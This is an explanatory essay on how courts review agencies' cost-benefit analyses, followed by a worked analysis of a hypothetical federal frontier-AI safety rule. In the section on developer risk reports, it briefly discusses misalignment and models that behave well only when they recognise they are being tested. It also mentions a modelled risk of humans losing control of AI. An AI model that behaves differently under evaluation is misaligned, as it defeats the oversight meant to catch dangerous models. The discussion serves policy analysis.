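Judge Collyer had to find a duty to consider cost in a statute that hardly mentions it, but Congress has been more explicit with some other regulators. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Department of Transportation, may issue a safety standard only after "a reasoned determination" that its benefits justify its costs. The laws on securities and derivatives require regulators to consider economic effects but give them more freedom in how they do it. Judges applying these statutes have often checked the agencies' figures line by line. When they struck a rule down, the agency could usually have obtained the missing figure.

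### Shut-off valves and the odds of a rupture

In 2010 a gas pipeline burst in San Bruno, California. The explosion and fire killed eight people, injured 51, and destroyed or damaged more than 100 houses. Gas kept escaping for 95 minutes, and federal investigators found that automatic or remote-controlled valves could have reduced the property damage. The next year, Congress told the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) to require such valves, if appropriate, on new transmission lines, which carry gas and oil over long distances. PHMSA's 2022 rule also covered some gathering lines, the pipes that collect gas and oil from wells.

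Two industry groups challenged only the part about gathering lines, and they won. In *GPA Midstream Association v. United States Department of Transportation*, Judge Ginsburg (2023) explained that PHMSA had never worked out what the valves would cost or achieve on those lines. A 1996 law requires PHMSA to publish an analysis with each proposal so that expert committees and the public can check it, but the analysis for this proposal left out gathering lines. The committees advised PHMSA to deal with those lines later, but PHMSA included them anyway. Its final analysis counted the miles of gathering line affected but otherwise assumed that the data for transmission lines would apply to them.

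PHMSA argued that the two kinds of line pose similar risks. Ginsburg accepted that they might, but similar risks do not imply similar costs. By PHMSA's own figures, the equipment costs twice as much for operators with manual valves as for those with motorized ones, and gathering companies may own fewer motorized valves. PHMSA replied that the rule covered so few gathering lines that including them would barely change its total cost. But PHMSA was comparing one cost with another, and didn't show that the valves were worth their price on gathering lines.

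PHMSA put no figure on the benefits either, saying it had no detailed projection of the accidents the rule would prevent. Ginsburg found this unpersuasive because any estimate of benefits requires a projection. PHMSA relied instead on an Oak Ridge National Laboratory study of the damage that faster valves could avoid. The Oak Ridge engineers assumed that the pipe was certain to break and that it would be completely severed, the worst kind of break. They also noted that the real chance of a break was low, but PHMSA cited the avoided damage without adjusting for that low probability.

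Suppose a valve would cut the damage from a complete break by $20 million, and the pipe it protects has a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a break each year. The valve's expected benefit is $2,000 a year, far less than the $20 million it would save if a break were certain. Ginsburg wrote that a rational analysis has to consider the probability of a rupture as well as the harm. FSOC could at least argue that its statute required it to assume a company's distress, but PHMSA had no such text, and it kept detailed records of how often pipelines fail.

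Ginsburg thought another flaw was even more important. Most of the severe damage from a gas fire happens before a valve can close. Even assuming a complete break, Oak Ridge found no net safety benefit for gas pipelines in any of its scenarios unless the valves closed within 10 minutes. PHMSA's rule gave operators 30 minutes, counted from when they identified the rupture. PHMSA itself had written that most of the property damage would probably have happened by then. It said it expected operators to act faster than the rule required, but didn't explain why or say by how much.

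He raised these two points partly as advice for any future rule, much as Judge Smith had done with discounting in the asbestos case. They are still a strong warning to an agency that describes a disaster vividly but says little about how often it happens or whether the precaution would work. The rule remained in force for transmission lines, the kind that burst at San Bruno, because nobody had challenged that part. PHMSA wrote the exception for gathering lines into its regulations that August.

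### The cost of a safety margin

PHMSA lost again the following year, this time mainly over costs. A 2022 rule had set many standards for inspecting and repairing gas transmission lines. The pipeline companies' trade association supported most of the rule but challenged five standards. In *Interstate Natural Gas Association of America v. PHMSA*, Judge Pan (2024) struck down four of them.

| Subject | What PHMSA required | How PHMSA treated the cost | Result |
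|---|---|---|---|
| Corroded seams | Immediate repair of some seams, including those made by newer high-frequency welding | Said there was none, citing an industry standard that covered only older low-frequency welds | Struck down for high-frequency welds |
| Cracks | Immediate repair if the pipe would fail below 1.25 times its maximum allowed pressure, up from 1.1 times | Made no estimate | Struck down |
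| Dents | A new inspection within one-fifth of the time the dent would take to cause a failure | Did not discuss it | Struck down, with the rest of the procedure for evaluating dents |
| Corrosive gas | A program to monitor and limit corrosion | Said there was none, then said it was hard to determine | Struck down |
| Corrosion cracking | At least three excavations for each segment inspected by digging | Called it negligible | Upheld |

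The standards for cracks and dents were safety margins, which engineers commonly use when they can't predict exactly when something will fail. If engineers expect a dent to cause a failure in ten years, PHMSA's safety factor of five means inspecting it again within two years. The industry wanted a factor of two, which would allow five years. PHMSA cited a publication that recommended a factor between two and five, but did not explain why it chose the top of that range or what the extra inspections would cost.

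PHMSA argued in court that high-frequency seams were especially likely to fail. Pan answered that this was evidence of the standard's benefits and could not replace an estimate of its costs. At least under this statute, then, an agency must estimate the cost of its precautions even when the danger is serious. Pan did not find that any of the four standards cost too much. PHMSA had reported nearly 150 corrosion incidents in 12 years, with $200 million in damage, or about $17 million a year. It could have used that figure to show roughly how much the corrosion standard could cost and still be worthwhile.

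The court upheld the fifth standard for reasons unrelated to the quality of PHMSA's analysis. The association had objected to a wording change that might have tripled the number of excavations, but PHMSA assured the court that the change had no effect. The association had raised its other complaints too late. This standard had the smallest claimed benefit, since PHMSA did not expect it to make any measurable difference to safety on its own.

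### Shareholder votes and financial crises

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must consider whether its rules will promote "efficiency, competition, and capital formation." In 2010 it adopted a rule that would have required companies to include shareholders' board candidates in their voting materials if those shareholders had held at least 3 percent of the votes for three years. Two business groups sued.

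In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Ginsburg (2011) struck down the SEC's rule, writing that the agency had framed its costs and benefits "inconsistently and opportunistically." The SEC cited predictions that shareholders at hundreds of companies would use the rule when it described the benefits, but expected few contests when it discussed the costs. It also suggested, without evidence, that directors might choose not to oppose shareholders' candidates.

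The SEC never estimated what companies would spend on these contests, though it had the information to do so. It expected about 51 companies a year to receive nominations. The Chamber of Commerce had told it that recent contests had cost larger companies $4 million to $14 million each, and smaller ones $800,000 to $3 million. Multiplying those figures by 51 gives roughly $40 million to $700 million a year. Even that wide range would have given the SEC a cost to compare with the benefits. The evidence for those benefits was mixed. One study found that companies with dissident directors did 19 to 40 percent worse than their peers over two years. The SEC discounted it and relied instead on two studies that Ginsburg found unpersuasive.

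Two of the three judges on that panel, Sentelle and Brown, also heard a challenge to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives. After the 2008 crisis, the CFTC required more mutual funds and similar companies to register and report on their derivatives trading. It hoped the data would help regulators notice growing dangers in the financial system. The Chamber of Commerce and a fund industry group complained that the CFTC had not quantified the value of preventing a future crisis.

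In *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, Judge Sentelle (2013) rejected the complaint, writing that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." The statute required the CFTC to consider and evaluate costs and benefits in light of five factors, such as protecting the public and sound risk management, and the CFTC met this requirement by discussing each factor. The challengers also objected that the CFTC lacked market data. Sentelle pointed out that the rule was meant to collect such data, so requiring the data first would make the rule impossible to adopt.

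This is the most helpful of these decisions for an agency guarding against a rare disaster, and it drew criticism from the financial industry. FindKnowDo's *ICI Chamber of Commerce v. CFTC*, a commentary on the ruling, complained that it set a lower standard than the SEC cases. The CFTC may also have done better work. In *Swaps Provisions of Dodd-Frank Act*, Berkovitz (2014), who was the CFTC's general counsel while it was writing its post-crisis rules, recalls that the agency improved its analyses during that period, partly because the SEC kept losing in court. In any case, the two rulings are consistent, because the SEC had left out a cost that it could have estimated from past contests, whereas nobody could say how much a set of reporting forms would reduce the chance of a financial crisis.

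In 2023 the Fifth Circuit considered how far an agency can rely on the claim that a rule's effects cannot be measured. The SEC had required companies to explain purchases of their own shares and report them in more detail, because it worried that some executives used these buybacks to raise their own pay. In *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. SEC*, Judge Smith (2023), who also wrote the asbestos opinion, agreed with Sentelle that the SEC had no general duty to quantify. But the SEC had said it could not quantify many of the rule's effects and had asked the public for data that would help. The challengers made three suggestions, including repeating a British study with American data, and the SEC admitted that it had never considered any of them.

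Smith also found that the SEC had not shown improper buybacks to be a real problem. The SEC had argued that investors could be uncertain about a company's motives as long as improper buybacks were possible. Smith replied that how much people should worry about an uncertain harm depends on its probability and its size. He thought agencies should treat matters of "low probability or low magnitude" very differently from those where both are high. Read literally, that groups a rare catastrophe with a trivial harm. His broader point, that concern should rise with both probability and size, is closer to expected value and would let an enormous loss make up for a small probability. He did not have to choose between these readings because the SEC had shown neither the probability nor the size of the harm.

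The court gave the SEC 30 days to correct the rule and refused its request for more time. Smith struck the rule down that December. An agency that had to build a model of a rare disaster from scratch would have little chance of meeting such a deadline.

### Putting a price on carbon

An agency that leaves a benefit unquantified still has to give it some weight. NHTSA, the agency from the seatbelt case, did not do so when it set fuel economy standards for light trucks in 2006. It tightened the standards until the cost of a further improvement equaled the benefit, and it priced effects such as noise, traffic congestion and energy security. But it gave no value to reducing carbon dioxide, arguing that published estimates varied too much.

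In *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* (2008), Judge Betty Fletcher of the Ninth Circuit accepted that estimates of the value of cutting carbon emissions varied, but wrote that the value was "certainly not zero." She did not choose a number for NHTSA. She objected that leaving carbon out of the calculation had the same effect as valuing it at zero, which weakened the fuel economy standards. The CFTC, by contrast, had discussed the benefit it could not price and relied on it. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning is especially useful against an agency that prices several uncertain effects but omits another because it is uncertain.

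The federal government then developed a common figure, the social cost of carbon, which is the damage in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An interagency group published its first estimates in 2010. To estimate it, analysts project population, income and emissions, then calculate the resulting warming and the economic damage it would cause. They repeat the calculation with slightly higher emissions, discount the added damage to the year of the extra emissions, and divide it by the number of extra tons.

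Because future warming is uncertain, the group ran each calculation thousands of times with different assumptions. The most important was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The group gave it a median of 3°C, with about a two-thirds chance of falling between 2 and 4.5°C and a long tail of higher values, which it cut off at 10°C. It ran 10,000 random draws for each combination of three economic models and five scenarios, then averaged the 150,000 results at each discount rate.

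Averaging gives extreme warming some influence even though it is unlikely. Suppose a ton does $30 of damage in 95 percent of the results and $300 in the other 5 percent. The average is $43.50, and the rare results account for about a third of it. An analyst who used only the most likely outcome would report $30.

The group also published a figure for worse-than-expected outcomes, the 95th percentile of the results at a 3 percent discount rate. In its 2016 update, the average for a ton emitted in 2020 was $42 at that rate, and the 95th percentile was $123, both in 2007 dollars. The damage could therefore be about three times the average, but the 95th percentile does not describe the worst cases, since 5 percent of the results are higher.

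This method handles a wide range of temperatures better than it handles catastrophe. The economic models estimate the damage from extreme warming largely by extending assumptions about milder warming, because no one has observed a modern economy at 6 or 8°C of warming. The economist Robert Pindyck has argued that economists can therefore learn almost nothing from them about the possibility that matters most. The calculation also avoids Weitzman's dismal theorem by assumption, because the 10°C limit and the models' modest damage estimates keep the total finite. The resulting average is defensible for the futures economists can model, but it probably leaves out some of the tail.

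The Department of Energy used the social cost of carbon to support efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators, which it expected to save 2.89 quadrillion British thermal units of energy over the equipment's lifetime. Industry groups argued that the department had no authority to count environmental benefits, that the figure was unsound, and that the department had compared worldwide benefits with national costs. The Seventh Circuit upheld the standards in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*, in an opinion by Judge Ripple (2016). The court accepted the department's explanation that carbon emitted in the United States does damage everywhere. The official estimate was then $36 a ton, as Cama (2016) reported in *Court Backs Obama's Climate Change Accounting*.

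The law firm Foley Hoag described the opinion as largely an exercise in *Chevron* deference. Now that the Supreme Court has overruled *Chevron*, an agency can still expect deference on its choice of models and the range of temperatures, but not on whether its statute lets it count carbon at all or include damage abroad.

The figure has since lost its official status. The Biden administration had restored an interim value of $51 a ton, and in 2023 EPA published its own estimate of $190 at a 2 percent discount rate. On January 20, 2025, President Trump disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates in the executive order *Unleashing American Energy*. In May, OIRA directed agencies by memorandum to stop putting a dollar value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly requires it. Where a statute does, agencies should do only the minimum required and count only domestic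 effects.

EPA followed this policy in February 2026, when it repealed its greenhouse gas limits for cars and trucks without pricing the additional warming. An agency that relies on a detailed comparison of other costs and benefits while leaving out the cost of carbon emissions is open to the objection that succeeded in 2008. But EPA based the repeal mainly on the argument that the Clean Air Act gives it no power to set these limits, and a court that agrees will not need to consider the cost-benefit analysis.

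### How often judges look at the numbers

These cases give a misleading impression of how often courts do this, because lawyers and scholars remember the rules that courts struck down. *Judicial Review of Agency Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2015), by Caroline Cecot and Kip Viscusi, examines a broader sample of 38 decisions. They concluded that judges were able and willing to catch serious flaws, such as omitted effects and hidden assumptions, but that some judges examined the analyses much more closely than others. Thirty-eight decisions is a small number compared with the thousands of rules that agencies issue each year.

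The wording of the statute explains part of the variation. In a 2018 study, Reeve Bull and Jerry Ellig found that judges tend to examine an agency's analysis more closely when Congress has specified which economic effects the agency must consider. But even under a strict statute, agencies may rarely lose. GPA Midstream, one of the groups that challenged the valve rule, calls its victory the first successful attack on a PHMSA cost-benefit analysis, and it came 27 years after Congress required those analyses.

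None of these counts can show how many rules agencies weakened or dropped because they feared losing in court, or how many analyses they improved for the same reason. Berkovitz's account of the CFTC suggests that a few prominent defeats can change the work of agencies that were not parties to those cases.

### Whether judges should insist on numbers

In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation under Uncertainty* (2016), Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, ask how an agency can know that a rule is worth its cost if it has not valued the main benefit. An official who approves the rule has implicitly decided that the benefit is large enough, so Masur and Posner want the official to state a best guess and revise it as evidence comes in. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018), they argue that courts can review such estimates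 and should require them. Judges already assess expert evidence on damages and market power, and an agency that expects a judge to check its figures has a reason to do the research.

John Coates, a Harvard law professor, thinks agencies can't reliably produce the numbers this requires. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Financial Regulation* (2015), he examined several major financial rules and found that nobody could quantify their effects with any precision. The estimates depended so heavily on contestable assumptions that he called them "guesstimates." If a court insists on numbers anyway, the agency will supply them, but they may make its judgment look more scientific than it is.

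Other critics say the demand is biased. Since costs are usually easier to estimate than the value of avoiding a disaster, a judge who counts only quantified effects will see mostly costs. In *Michigan*, an article about the mercury case, Packard collects several such criticisms, including that agencies overestimate compliance costs because they assume firms won't find cheaper methods. She distinguishes formal analysis, in which the agency prices everything, from the informal kind Benjamin Franklin recommended to a friend. Franklin listed the reasons for and against a decision in two columns and estimated their weights.

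The criticism of bias is right about formal analysis but fits these court rulings less well. PHMSA lost four standards in 2024 because it had not properly addressed their costs, and the SEC lost the shareholder case partly for the same reason. The one agency that relied on preventing a financial crisis won without putting a dollar value on that benefit. The most worrying decision for tail risks is the gathering-lines ruling, in which Ginsburg called it troubling that PHMSA had quantified no benefits. But that case concerned pipeline ruptures, which happen often enough for an agency to estimate their frequency.

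Cass Sunstein takes a position between the two camps in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017). He thinks an agency usually acts arbitrarily if it imposes a rule whose costs exceed its benefits, unless the statute requires the rule or the agency has a good reason, such as fairness to the people at risk. But he thinks judges should accept an agency's reasonable explanation that it cannot quantify a cost or benefit. He suggests that courts could uphold even a rule costing $600 million and meant to prevent a financial crisis without an estimate of its benefits.

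A break-even calculation shows why that is plausible. If a crisis would cost $10 trillion, a rule costing $600 million a year breaks even if it lowers the yearly chance of a crisis by 6 in 100,000. If crises happen about once every 30 years, that is only about 0.2 percent of the risk.

Masur and Posner could fairly reply that an agency might claim an effect that small for almost any rule, even a useless one. The calculation is therefore not enough, and the agency also needs evidence that its rule would interrupt the chain of events leading to the disaster. The Oak Ridge engineers' evidence on gas pipelines counted against PHMSA's rule, because a valve that closes half an hour after the break does little good, even if the fire is severe.

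## The numbers behind a rule on frontier AI

Suppose a federal agency issued a rule on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing a model, the largest developers would have to test it for dangerous abilities and keep it on secure computer systems. They would also have to report serious incidents to the government. Together they would spend $2 billion a year to comply, an illustrative figure rather than an estimate.

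The agency would have to start from what developers already do. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. The agency could count only the costs and benefits that the federal rule adds to these laws and to companies' voluntary work. The $2 billion is therefore additional spending, and the agency has to justify it by an additional reduction in risk.

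### How large a reduction would pay for the rule

The break-even figures in this table are based on a value of $13 million per life, slightly below the Department of Transportation's figure, and include only American deaths. Costs and benefits both recur every year, so the discount rate doesn't affect the results.

| Americans killed | Loss | What the rule must achieve to break even |
|---|---|---|
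| 50 | $650 million | Prevent about three such events a year |
| 1 million | $13 trillion | Cut the yearly probability by about 1 in 6,500 |
| 340 million (everyone) | $4,420 trillion | Cut the yearly probability by about 1 in 2.2 million |

Fifty deaths is near the minimum that SB 53 treats as a catastrophe. Nobody expects the rule to prevent several such AI-caused events a year, so the agency couldn't defend it on accidents of that size alone. If everyone in the country might die, almost any reduction in that risk would be enough to justify the rule, but the agency would face the fanaticism problem from the collider cases. Most of the argument would be about disasters between these two sizes.

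The break-even figure for 340 million deaths looks less strange when worked out per person. The rule costs about $6 a year for each American. If a life is valued at $13 million, people would pay $6 to lower their own yearly risk of death by about 1 in 2.2 million.

### How much of the danger the rule would remove

Even if a disaster is likely, the rule is justified only if it reduces the risk enough. If the event that kills a million people has a 0.1 percent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $13 billion a year. Cutting that risk by 10 percent is worth $1.3 billion a year, so the rule would fail the cost-benefit test, but it would pass if it cut the risk by 20 percent, which is worth $2.6 billion.

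| Yearly chance of the million-death event | Rule removes 2% | Rule removes 10% | Rule removes 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $26 million | $130 million | $260 million |
| 0.1% | $260 million | $1.3 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 1% | $2.6 billion | $13 billion | $26 billion |

Overestimating the rule's effectiveness tenfold inflates an agency's estimate of its benefits as much as overestimating the danger tenfold. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 0.01 percent, the rule's costs exceed its benefits even if it eliminates the risk, because the expected loss is only $1.3 billion a year.

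The agency could estimate the rule's effectiveness by breaking it into steps. Perhaps the developers covered by the rule account for 80 percent of the danger, the tests would catch half of the dangerous models, and companies would fix half of those. Multiplying the three gives 20 percent, and the rule passes. If the tests would catch only a quarter of the dangerous models, the estimate drops to 10 percent and the rule fails. None of these steps has a long history to draw a figure from, but engineers can run experiments on some of them, for example by planting a known flaw in a model and seeing whether testers find it.

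### What surveys and forecasters offer

To estimate the size of the danger, an agency would probably turn first to expert opinion. The most useful recent figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events).

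The median expert gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters said 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Spread evenly over the period, the experts' figure comes to about 4 percent a year. If each event killed only 50 people, preventing every event would be worth about $26 million a year, far less than the rule would cost. If each did $100 billion in damage, the rule would break even by preventing half of them. The survey doesn't separate the two kinds of event, although the rule's benefits depend heavily on which kind occurs.

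The institute also asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of the world's population within five years. It described one future in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical work. These are the median experts' answers:

| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
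|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If 10 percent of Americans died, the loss would be about $440 trillion, and the rule would break even by cutting the yearly probability of such a catastrophe by 1 in 221,000. The experts' forecast of a 5 percent chance by 2050 is roughly 0.2 percent a year, so the rule would have to remove only about 1/500 of the risk, or about 1 percent if progress is slow. On these forecasts, even a slightly effective rule looks worth its cost in either scenario.

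To calculate an expected value, the agency would need the average of the experts' forecasts rather than the median. If five experts put a risk at 0.01, 0.1, 1, 5 and 20 percent, the median is 1 percent but the average is just over 5 percent. The forecasters may also have assumed that governments would adopt rules like this one. The median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI release on safety grounds by 2030, and some forecasters thought smaller disasters would lead governments to act before a bigger one. The risk without any new rule could therefore be higher than the forecasts.

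Surveys of AI researchers reach more people but ask vaguer questions. In one from 2022, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently and severely disempower humanity. The question set no deadline, so nobody can convert the answer into a yearly risk. AI Impacts has run these surveys four times since 2016, and its *FAQ* defends their method, but critics have found that researchers' answers can change implausibly with small changes in wording. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey want to slow or stop frontier development. This preference is evidence of serious concern, but an agency can't put it into the formula.

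### How well forecasters have done

Nobody can score a forecast of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked how well the same groups had judged the pace of AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

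Some of the forecasts were far too low. Todd, who expected faster progress than most of the panel, predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

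Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were mostly close, including 40 percent for FrontierMath against an actual 40.7. The exception was a test of hacking skill, on which AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. This error is concerning because the Forecasting Research Institute's panel named cyberattacks as one of the most likely causes of a major AI disaster.

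These errors are a reason to give more weight to the rapid-progress column of the risk forecasts, but doing so affects the rule less than one might expect. An agency that considered slow and rapid progress equally likely would put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 3 percent. If Todd's scoring persuaded it that rapid progress was 90 percent likely, the figure would rise to 4.6 percent. The forecasts of harm *given* rapid progress matter at least as much, and Todd could not test those. He notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had little effect so far on GDP and employment, so people can apparently be wrong about how capable the models will become and still be right about the consequences, at least for a while.

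### Scenarios priced by underwriters

A panel's answer gives the agency a number with very little support. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose building one from specific events. One team writes detailed stories of how an AI catastrophe could unfold. Insurance underwriters, working independently, then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Officials combine the results, and the process repeats.

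The proposal borrows from terrorism insurance. In 2024, the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive cesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind blowing toward the northeast. Nothing like it had ever happened. Because the government told insurers to assume the explosion, the exercise is a precedent for estimating the damage from an imagined disaster, but not its probability.

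An agency could adapt the method by having underwriters price each scenario with and without the rule. Suppose they think the rule would cut the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic that kills a million Americans from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 2,500. That reduction of 1 in 10,000 is worth $1.3 billion a year. Suppose they also think it would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack on the power grid from 1 in 50 to 1 in 80, which is worth $375 million a year. The total is about $1.7 billion a year, so the rule narrowly fails the cost-benefit test.

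A frontier AI rule that fails a cost-benefit test might have passed if the analysis had included one more scenario. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. An analysis based on history alone covers just the first group. Adding scenarios brings the estimate closer to the full danger, though an agency could count the same disaster twice if the scenarios overlap. Carpenter and colleagues expect the method to restrain exaggerated fears as well, because someone has to turn a vague worry into a chain of events that an underwriter can examine.

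The underwriters would still be guessing at the probabilities, and no market exists yet to correct their guesses. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, notes that insurance policies typically exclude catastrophic risks of this kind. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a specialized insurer covering the few leading developers could price these risks and make the companies more careful, but is unlikely to form unless the government requires the insurance. No AI developer could compensate the victims of a $13 trillion disaster. Trout argues that developers may not take enough care on their own because a company can't pay for damage greater than everything it owns.

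### What the developers report

The developers know more about their models than any forecaster does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a long *Risk Report* (August 2026) covering misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions), the automation of AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. On misalignment, the company makes a series of claims and states their likelihood in words. It considers hidden, severe misalignment across all of a model's behavior "very unlikely," and thinks that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely" to be prevented if it exists. Anthropic also raised its overall rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low."

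An agency can't calculate an expected loss from a $13 trillion harm and a probability described only as "low." If "low" means a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 for the million-death event, the rule pays for itself by removing about 15 percent of the danger. At 1 in 10,000, it wouldn't pay for itself even if it removed all of the danger. The agency would have to ask the company for a range of probabilities, or choose a range itself and explain the choice.

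On October 20, 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, and attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was relatively light and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had a veto over the review but removed nothing.

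This review affects both the agency's estimate of the risk and its estimate of how well the required tests would work. If risk is low because the models can't yet do much harm, an estimate made in July could be out of date by the time the agency publishes its rule. If the leading methods might miss a dangerous model, the agency should be cautious about assuming that its tests would catch half of them. A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass every test the rule requires, and Anthropic lists as a limit of its argument that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

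METR had more access when it studied how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The public can't fully check these judgments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. A federal agency could demand such evidence but would face the same pressure to keep it secret.

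### What economists think prevention is worth

Two published estimates suggest that the country should spend far more than $2 billion a year. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley consider disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over the next century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Treating the three as independent gives a combined risk of about 17 percent a century, or 1.85 percent a decade. Such a disaster would kill at least five billion of a world population of nine billion, so each American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

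Ord's figure for AI alone implies that each American faces a risk of death of a little under 0.6 percent per decade. At $13 million a life, removing that risk would be worth about $26 trillion. Ten years of the rule would cost $20 billion, so it would break even by removing less than a tenth of 1 percent of the risk. Shulman and Thornley count only people alive today, so their argument doesn't depend on the disputed value of future generations. But it relies heavily on Ord's numbers, which they admit are most speculative for AI, and it assumes that the risk is the same in every decade, although they acknowledge that it may be lower in this one.

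In a 2025 paper, the Stanford economist Charles Jones estimates that Americans gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, or about a million deaths. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified under a wide range of assumptions, even if people care only about themselves. For the United States, that is about $300 billion, or 150 times the cost of the rule.

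Jones's result depends on an assumption about how much risk each dollar removes, and there is little evidence for any particular value. Shulman and Thornley's estimate of the danger doesn't answer that question either. Both papers make a good case that an effective rule would be worth a great deal, but an agency would still have to show that pre-release testing, containment and incident reporting are effective.

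### What the rule might cost besides the $2 billion

The $2 billion covers only what companies spend to comply. It excludes the benefits people would lose if testing delayed the companies' models. Todd reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $100 billion a year by July 2026, and customers presumably value the models at more than they pay.

Suppose that the annual benefit of AI models to Americans grows by $120 billion each year as the models improve, and that testing delays every release by a month. People would always be using models a month behind those they would otherwise have, at a cost of $10 billion a year. Suppose also that treatments developed with AI save 1,200 more American lives each year than the year before. The same delay would then result in 100 more deaths a year, adding $1.3 billion to the cost. Compliance costs bring the total to $13.3 billion, and the rule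 would now fail even if it eliminated a 0.1 percent annual chance of a million deaths.

If testing took a week, the total would be about $4.6 billion, and the rule would have to remove about 35 percent of that risk. The length of the delay can therefore matter more than the companies' total spending on compliance. Developers might avoid much of the delay by testing while still training a model. New drugs also spend years in clinical trials, so a month's delay to a model may not delay a treatment by a month. But an agency that left delay out of its analysis could be omitting the largest cost.

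Delay also depends on where the resources for safety come from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable models, and safety research. If the extra computing power for safety comes from customers, they get less service now, but better models arrive on time. If it comes from research into more capable models, those models and their benefits arrive later. In one version, Gan assumes a 25 percent chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Customers give up services worth about two months of the 18-month period studied, and the extra safety work lowers the chance to 14 percent. Because the 25 percent is an assumption, the result shows how a trade-off could work but doesn't estimate the danger.

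A 2024 paper by Jones weighs the economic growth AI could bring against the risk of extinction. In one example, AI makes incomes grow by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent yearly chance of killing everyone, and society can stop at any time. If extra income loses value slowly as people get richer (logarithmic utility), the best plan is to continue for about 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses value somewhat faster, society should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would also greatly reduce ordinary deaths, because longer lives don't lose value the way extra income does. Forgone medical benefits are therefore the strongest item on the cost side of a rule, and an agency should estimate them separately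 from the economic ones.

Some AI development might move abroad. If developers responsible for a quarter of the danger left the country and carried on as before, a rule that would have removed 20 percent of the risk would remove only 15 percent. Its benefit would fall from $2.6 billion to $1.95 billion, just below its original cost. Americans could still die in a disaster that started elsewhere, and foreign developers with weaker safeguards might become more competitive. The agency could limit these effects by applying the rule to any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, since few large developers would want to give up American customers.

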